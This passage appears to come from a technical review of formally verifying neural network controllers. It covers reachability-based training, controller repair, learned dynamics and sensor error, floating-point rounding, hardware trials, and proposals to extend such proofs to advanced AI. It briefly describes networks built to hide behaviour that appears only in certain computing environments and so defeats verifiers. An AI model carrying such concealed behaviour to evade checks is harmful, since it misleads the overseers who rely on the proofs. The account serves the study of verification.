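Long horizons would soon exhaust the memory of a graphics processor. *Incremental verification* avoids this by cutting the horizon into short stretches and starting each one from the box at the end of the previous one. Unlike symbolic propagation, this discards the relations between variables at every boundary, but it is much faster. In lane following, 20 rounds of training on one cell with a 20-step horizon took 25 seconds instead of 186. Wu and colleagues expect the boxes at the boundaries to be tight because earlier phases trained the controller to keep them tight.

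The curriculum alone does not guarantee safety from every initial state. A final verification identifies the initial states that remain unproved, and Wu and colleagues group them by the safety condition that fails. They then train a copy of the controller for each group and repeat until every initial state has a controller with a proof. In operation, the system uses the controller matched to its initial state. With a single controller, the proofs covered 97.6 percent of the initial set for a drone among fixed obstacles in a vertical plane, 96.9 percent for the same drone among moving obstacles, and 74.7 percent for a drone in three dimensions. With several controllers, they covered the entire initial set in all three cases.

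The next table compares the results with those of five other methods for safe reinforcement learning. Each horizon is the longest for which the verifier proved every starting state safe.

| Task | State variables | Steps proved | Best of the other methods | Reward | Highest reward of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
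| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

These horizons are short in real time. The drone models advance by 0.02 seconds per step, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. Beyond these horizons, the evidence comes from simulation, in which none of 10 million sampled starting states led to a violation within 500 steps.

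The comparison also shows that a controller can behave safely in tests even when the verifier cannot prove it safe. Among moving obstacles, one of the other methods kept the drone safe for 99.6 percent of the sampled starting states, but the verifier could prove safety over 50 steps for 0.0 percent of the initial set.

Later work uses similar losses for other purposes. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train controllers that a loose verifier can check during operation. This verifier needs little compute, and they tested the approach on models of a quadrotor and a unicycle. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* also trains the network that models the plant, and uses reachable sets to choose and refine planned actions. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using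 Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces single training states with zonotopes. One part of its loss makes the output accurate at the centre of the set, and another pulls the other outputs towards the same target.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Further training changes the controller everywhere, so fixing one failure can cause another. Lu and colleagues measured this by changing a network's parameters at random and keeping changes that helped in failing regions. For the underwater vehicle, 9 of the 141 rectangles that had passed verification no longer passed. For an underpowered car on a hill, 29 of 366 regions could no longer be verified.

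They then rejected every change that made a sampled run from a protected region fail. With this rule, no region lost its proof. They counted a failing region as repaired if all 100 sampled starts in it succeeded, which is weaker than a proof. The method repaired 81.4 percent of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5 percent for the car, but the number of rectangles with a proof rose only from 141 to 173 out of 2,000.

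Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, overwrite individual decisions of a trained controller without changing its parameters. Their method, ReachECO, needs a controller that divides the state space into cells and takes a single action in each. They train controllers built from lookup tables, which round their inputs much as Bak and Tran rounded the inputs of the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier can then look up the exact action for each cell instead of bounding a network's outputs.

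The decision that needs changing may come well before the crash. Suppose a car is 19 metres behind another, closing at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². If it coasts for one second, the gap shrinks to 9 metres. Stopping the approach takes 10 metres even under full braking, so the car hits the one ahead about 1.4 seconds later. The repair therefore has to make the car brake at 19 metres.

ReachECO finds such decisions as follows:

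1. Compute reachable boxes forward until one leads into the unsafe set or into a region already known to be inescapable.
2. Try other actions in the failing box.
3. If none is safe, go back one step and look for an action after which every resulting box still has a safe action. Go back further if necessary.
4. Pass all the workable options to a solver, which chooses one action for each cell and tries to stay close to the original controller.
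5. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues proved that this procedure always ends, either with a certified controller or with "unknown". It finds a repair if some choice among the actions it tries would pass its over-approximate check, provided the solver does not time out.

They certified all nine controllers they tested:

| Task | Controllers | What the repair changed | Reward before | Reward after |
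|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 | The action in 8.2 percent of states, on average | 2,434 | 3,861 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 1 | 1 | 5 cells | 3.066 | 3.066 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 2 | 1 | Nothing | 2.994 | 2.994 |
| Spacecraft docking, controller 3 | 1 | 3,309 cells, under 0.001 percent of the total | 3.003 | 3.060 |
| Car among obstacles | 1 | 39 cells | Not reported | Not reported |

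The cruise control proof covers unlimited time. The reward rose because the original controllers had crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated trips, and each collision subtracts 2,000 points. The docking proofs cover more than 850 steps and a larger initial set than the one in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, which no tool in the 2025 competition could certify in full. Repair and verification together took 15 to 65 minutes per controller.

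The 8.2 percent for cruise control comes from runs in which ReachECO started with the exact inescapable set. When it started with only a gap of zero marked as unsafe, it changed 12.6 percent of states, partly because full braking was then the only possible replacement.

Kresse and colleagues also fine-tuned the same cruise controllers on the verifier's counterexamples. This also produced safety proofs, but it changed the action in 97 percent of states. Fine-tuning a ReLU network changed the action in 48 percent of states, but most of those changes must have been small, because the average change was the same as in the repair. Fine-tuning took about half an hour, compared with 2 seconds for ReachECO.

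Design-while-verify learning can start from random parameters and works with any controller the verifier can handle, but it may never find a solution. ReachECO preserves most of an existing controller and always gives an answer, but it works only on controllers built from cells. Its backward search can also be slow. For gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not record inescapable regions, 29 seconds when it recorded them along the way, and 3 seconds when it had them exactly. The test systems had at most four state variables.

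### Good controllers that are hard to prove

Training against a verifier favours controllers with small computed reachable sets. It will therefore steer away from a better controller, even a safe one, if the verifier cannot bound that controller's reachable sets tightly.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with cruise control. The car has to brake to avoid the unsafe set and then accelerate towards its goal, so the action must change steeply with the state. When they tried to train a neural network over 75 steps, the verifier overestimated the set of reachable states so much that changing the parameters had no visible effect on the result. To work within the verifier's limits, they eventually used a network for the first 6 steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

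Wu and colleagues report that their controller earned 44 percent less reward than the highest-scoring alternative in lane following and 16 percent less with the three-dimensional drone. The gap was only 2 to 3 percent with the other drones, and when avoiding vehicles their controller earned slightly more than any alternative.

Some of these losses come from the safety requirement itself. The highest-scoring method for the three-dimensional drone violated a safety condition from about 12 percent of the sampled starts, so it is unfair to expect a safe controller to match its reward. Unsafe behavior by the other methods cannot explain the loss in lane following, where they were safe from more than 99.9 percent of starts. Lane following had the longest horizon and was the only task with a single controller for all starts. Either difference may have forced the controller to be more cautious, but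 Wu and colleagues did not test this.

HorizontalCAS paid in a different way, since the networks that Julian and Kochenderfer retrained to pass with looser turn rates gave pilots more alerts.

In spacecraft docking, the three certified controllers scored only 1 to 3 percent lower than the ARCH-COMP network, which has still not been proved safe. Part of this small difference may come from training rather than from the lookup tables or the repair.

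The car among obstacles shows that a repair can help verification with little effect on driving. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. Kresse and colleagues note that the simulated car almost never enters some of the cells they changed. Those cells may contain rare dangers that the simulations missed, or the danger may be spurious. If it is spurious, the change affects only the few runs that pass through those cells, whereas a penalty during training can make a controller more cautious everywhere.

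## What a proof about the model says about the real system

Every safety proof described so far establishes a statement of the same form:

*If the system starts in I, the plant moves as f describes, every disturbance lies in D, the controller receives the inputs that the model gives it, and the computer executes exactly the function π, then the state stays out of U throughout the horizon.*

The proof shows that the system never enters the unsafe set if the conditions hold, but it doesn't show that the real machine meets those conditions. Engineers have to support that with measurements and their knowledge of the machine. If a condition is false, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the machine, which may or may not be safe.

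### A plant model learned from data

Engineers can usually write down the equations of motion for an aircraft or a car. Friction makes this difficult for a robot that pushes an object across a table, so they may instead train a network f̂ on recorded motion to predict the next state. A reachable set computed from f̂ alone contains the network's predictions, which may differ from the object's real motion. Shen and Chou (2026) therefore state in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics.

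A bound on the model's error can close this gap. The error enters the reachable set as one more disturbance:

x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), π(x(k))) + d(k), with each component dᵢ between −eᵢ and eᵢ

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, do this in continuous time. They compare the network's predictions with recorded transitions held out of training and derive the bounds eᵢ from the differences. The Hamilton–Jacobi computation then assumes the worst permitted error in every state. If pᵢ is the rate at which the value function V changes with state variable i, the worst error lowers the rate of change of V by |p₁|e₁ + … + |pₙ|eₙ.

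Even a small bound on model error can make a proof fail. In the earlier one-variable example, where each step halves x, a model error of up to 0.1 per step means the smallest reachable state falls from 1 to 0.4 after one step, 0.1 after two, and −0.05 after three, which is unsafe. Halving the error bound delays the failure by only one step. These reachable sets are exact, so only a better model or a controller that keeps the state further from zero would help.

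Gupta and Hwang tested their method on a simulated ground robot and a simulated aircraft. For the ground robot, they also computed the reachable set from the true equations and again concluded that the controller was unsafe. This check isn't possible in a real application, where nobody has the true equations.

The main weakness is that recorded transitions cover only finitely many states. Suppose the error is at most ε at every recorded state and action, and no other relevant pair is further than r from a recorded one. If the true dynamics change by at most L per unit of distance, and the model's predictions by at most M, the error everywhere is at most

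ε + (L + M) r

Engineers can calculate M from the network, but they have to assume a value for L because the plant is unknown. The resulting bound may also be very loose. *From Global to Local* (2026) avoids a similar constant when it bounds how far nearby trajectories drift apart. It estimates the drift from random samples, which gives a less conservative bound but only a probabilistic certificate.

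*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) bounds prediction errors using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the form of the dynamics. In its basic version, the analyst sorts n held-out prediction errors by size and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. A new error then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. For 99 errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. Reachability analysis then checks whether every state within the bounds is safe.

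This guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that reordering the old and new observations would not change their joint probability. Successive steps of one trajectory are generally not exchangeable. One remedy is to bound each step separately and add up the probabilities of failure, but 95 percent confidence over 50 steps then requires 99.9 percent confidence at each step, and at least 999 held-out errors per step. Ma and colleagues instead give each trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error, and apply the method to whole trajectories.

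The probability is an average over trajectories, so the failures could all come from one kind of starting condition. Worn tyres or a retrained controller can make new trajectories differ from the recorded ones, and the stated probability then no longer holds.

### A controller that acts on an estimate

Most of the proofs so far assume that the controller receives the exact state. A real controller receives an estimate x̂, and in HorizontalCAS a 5 percent position error was enough to prevent a proof.

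The standard Hamilton–Jacobi equation does not cover this case, because it chooses the best control for the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying one fixed controller. They write the estimate as x̂ = x + e, where e lies in a bounded set E, and treat e as a second adversary alongside the disturbance d:

min( ∂V/∂t + min over d and e of ∇V · g(x, π(x + e), d), l(x) − V ) = 0

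For a simple control law, the worst error can be calculated exactly. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the actions that π can take for any estimate near x, and the computation assumes the worst action within those bounds. This is sound but makes the result more conservative.

In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then set bounds that contained a chosen fraction of them. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if it starts on the centre line and the network's errors stay within bounds that cover up to 99.68 percent of those measured. With bounds that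 cover 99.7 percent, the aircraft can leave the runway under the worst errors, but the researchers used their method to find settings of the steering formula that remain safe.

The uncovered 0.32 percent is about one error in 300. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, about 47 percent of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. One such error would probably not push the aircraft off the runway, since the proof allows for the worst permitted errors throughout the run, but the guarantee would not cover that run. The guarantee also depends on how closely the simulator's images resemble those of a real runway.

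In the second case study, a lunar rover navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can safely drive from each state without light, and used the result to switch on the lights only when necessary. For a conventional planning controller, they ran 10,000 random simulations from each state on a grid. These missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi computation found.

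Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV on a simpler rover problem. NNV's sets of unsafe starting states had 1.9 times the volume of theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times after 2.5 seconds. They attribute the growing difference to the wrapping effect. The comparison covers only three state variables, few enough for a grid to be practical.

### Camera images and laser scans

Lin and colleagues point out that bounds on e can always be wide enough to contain every error that occurs in operation. But nobody knows how wide that is for a camera, because the error depends on the image, and the same position can produce countless images under different light, weather and dirt on the lens.

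A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, and no known formula picks out the lists that a camera could produce at a given position. If an analyst takes a photograph of a runway and allows every pixel to vary slightly, the resulting set includes speckled patterns that no camera would record and leaves out the same runway with a long evening shadow across it.

Verification therefore needs a substitute for the sensor. One option, used in the taxiing study, is to bound the estimate's error, which leaves the images out of the proof. Another is to use a generative network that produces an image from the state and a few extra numbers, but Lin and colleagues leave such models to future work. A proof that used one would cover only the images the network can generate, and these may not include every image the camera records.

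Laser scanners (LiDAR) are easier to model because they measure distances along rays. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) divides a robot's surroundings into regions where each scan is a constant plus a linear function of the robot's position. This assumes the walls are known and every ray returns the correct distance.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) uses similar geometry for a small racing car in a hallway. Even accurate sensor equations make verification hard. Small uncertainty about the car's heading becomes large uncertainty about the controller's input. If a wall is 1 metre to the side, a ray that meets it at 15 degrees travels 3.9 metres, but one that meets it at 13 degrees travels 4.4 metres. Near a corner, a ray may also hit different walls, and the verifier, Verisig, has to follow each possibility. It could handle about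 40 rays, whereas the real scanner has 1,081. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the verification time.

A controller's performance can depend on which model is used in place of the real system. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) compares controllers on an idealised LiDAR model and on two more realistic ones. Every controller did better on the idealised model than on the other two, and there was little relation between the controllers' ranking on the idealised model and their ranking on the others.

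### Arithmetic on a real computer

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation. Subtracting 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

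Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, documented cases in which rounding errors invalidated a certificate. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, to certify that no permitted change to certain images would alter how a neural network classified them. They then found permitted changes that did alter the classification when standard software ran the network. The images were very close to the limit of what MIPVerify could certify, so tiny errors were enough.

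Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not be enough to guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a correct bound on the real-valued network need not bound the output of the network that a computer runs. They also built networks with behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary controller is unlikely to contain such behaviour by accident, but a manufacturer that accepts a network from an outside supplier cannot rule it out with a proof about the real-valued network.

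Rounding errors can make a closed-loop system unsafe even without an attacker. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds, the robot chooses a speed v towards the wall, and it can't reverse. Over real numbers, the rule p − Tv ≥ 0 keeps it safe forever. But a robot that has reached the wall must choose a speed of exactly zero, and any positive rounding error makes it collide. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated small errors can still bring it to the wall.

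If the robot can reverse, it can correct the error. With an error of at most δ in the speed, the rule becomes

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0

For T = 1 second and δ = 0.01 m/s, a robot 5 millimetres from the wall has to back away at 5 mm/s or more.

Teuber and colleagues found that one of the cruise control envelopes from VerSAILLE also fails under small errors in the controller's output. In the earlier example, a car that closes at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs a gap of 10 metres. If the gap is exactly 10 metres and rounding reduces the braking to 4.99 m/s² for one second, 2.495 metres remain, but full braking then needs 2.510 metres. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope and proved that it keeps the system safe for an unlimited time when the errors are bounded. The original envelope for vertical collision avoidance tolerated limited errors.

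They then used Daisy, a tool that chooses how many binary digits each calculation needs, to produce *fixed-point* code. Such code stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the binary point, so Daisy can guarantee that the code's error stays within the bound in the proof. This guarantee replaces the assumption of exact arithmetic.

### Trials on real machines

Ivanov and colleagues tested their racing car controllers in the hallway they had modelled. They trained 12 controllers that used 21 laser rays, and Verisig proved seven of them safe for seven seconds. The proof required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls wherever it started within a 20-centimetre range. Verisig had to split this range into pieces, and for one controller the 100 pieces took about 115 hours of computing time in total.

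Each controller then drove ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Result from Verisig | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, trained with DDPG | Proved, with pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5, trained with TD3 | Proved, with pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
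| 4, trained with DDPG | Not finished within the time limit | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1, trained with TD3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The crashes do not contradict the proofs, because the proofs relied on a sensor model that left out a fault of the real scanner. When a surface reflects a laser ray away, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall. Some reflections remained even with most surfaces covered. The controllers failed in a similar way in simulations with five missing rays, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that coped with such faults.

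The paper describes the proofs as strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. Its figures give little support for this, because controllers without a proof were safe in 45 of 50 runs and those with one in 64 of 70. Without the covers, the size of the pieces was more informative than whether the proof succeeded. Two of the proved controllers needed smaller pieces, which suggests they were more sensitive to their inputs, and both crashed in almost every run. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because it comes from only seven proved controllers and two training methods.

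Other hardware trials had better outcomes but tested less complete guarantees. In *Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (2022), a small wheeled robot with learned certificates avoided fixed obstacles and one that someone threw into its path. The model left out sensor error, and the robot often acted on old data because its scanner updated half as often as its controller. Shen and Chou used their reachable sets to plan how a real robot pushes a T-shaped block, but they had no bound on the learned model's error. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes five studies in which a delivery robot avoided collisions, with extra margins for errors in the model and the sensors. It states that a formal certificate would still require verification of the learned safety functions.

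A few test runs cannot confirm that a controller's risk of failure is very low. Ten independent runs without a crash are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a crash rate of up to 26 percent per run.

### Describing danger in the model's variables

A proof also depends on the definition of the unsafe set. Manganaris and colleagues explain in their survey that formal specifications are built from *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are true or false in each state of the model. *Temporal logic* combines them into requirements over time, such as "the robot is never in the conference room while it is occupied". For continuous quantities, a proposition compares a function of the state with a threshold. Defining a near mid-air collision takes two such comparisons, one for horizontal distance and one for vertical.

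The model must therefore contain every variable the danger depends on, and someone must write a formula that separates safe states from unsafe ones. The conference room rule requires a variable that records whether the room is occupied. A collision avoidance proof for two aircraft gives no guarantee about a third, because the model's state does not include it.

Some limits are easy to state for a general software agent, which may write programs, send messages and use websites. One example is that the agent never changes files outside a certain folder. But "never deceive anyone" depends on what people believe, and "never help someone cause serious harm" depends on what that person does later. To prove that the agent follows either rule, the model would have to include those people and how the agent's messages affect them. Designers could instead forbid a list of phrases, but a proof would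 then show only that the agent avoids those phrases.

Some researchers nevertheless want to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. Like the proofs about aircraft, it is conditional on a model, in this case the world model instead of the plant equations.

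Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs are about systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with those rules, he argues, a prover would need more accurate data about the initial state of the world than anyone could collect.

The disagreement is about how much detail a model needs to be useful. It need not predict everything exactly, because modellers can account for what they don't know by enlarging the set of disturbances, as Gupta and Hwang do for a learned plant. But each enlargement makes a proof harder to obtain and covers only the kinds of error the modellers thought of. The racing car failed because of reflections in a single hallway, which suggests how hard it would be to anticipate errors for an agent that deals with many people and computer systems. The objection is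 weaker for narrow tasks with measurable limits, such as keeping a vehicle in its lane.

### Current aviation guidance

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for regulating AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported a three-month public consultation. The proposal gives technical guidance that follows the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal's scope as data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), so it does not appear to address a controller that flies an aircraft without human involvement. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply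 this framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

EASA's framework includes *learning assurance*, which covers how developers build, train and check a learned component. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could contribute to it. Their report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, emphasises opportunities for such methods in the design of machine-learning systems, particularly neural networks. EASA's terms of reference for the new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, build on an earlier concept paper for Level 1 and Level 2 applications. EASA sets objectives in this framework but does not specify the tools and processes that developers must use to meet them.

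Formal verification can provide evidence, but it is not a fixed requirement. A manufacturer that submitted a reachability proof for a collision avoidance network would still have to justify the pilot model, the limits on sensor error and the range of encounters the proof covers.
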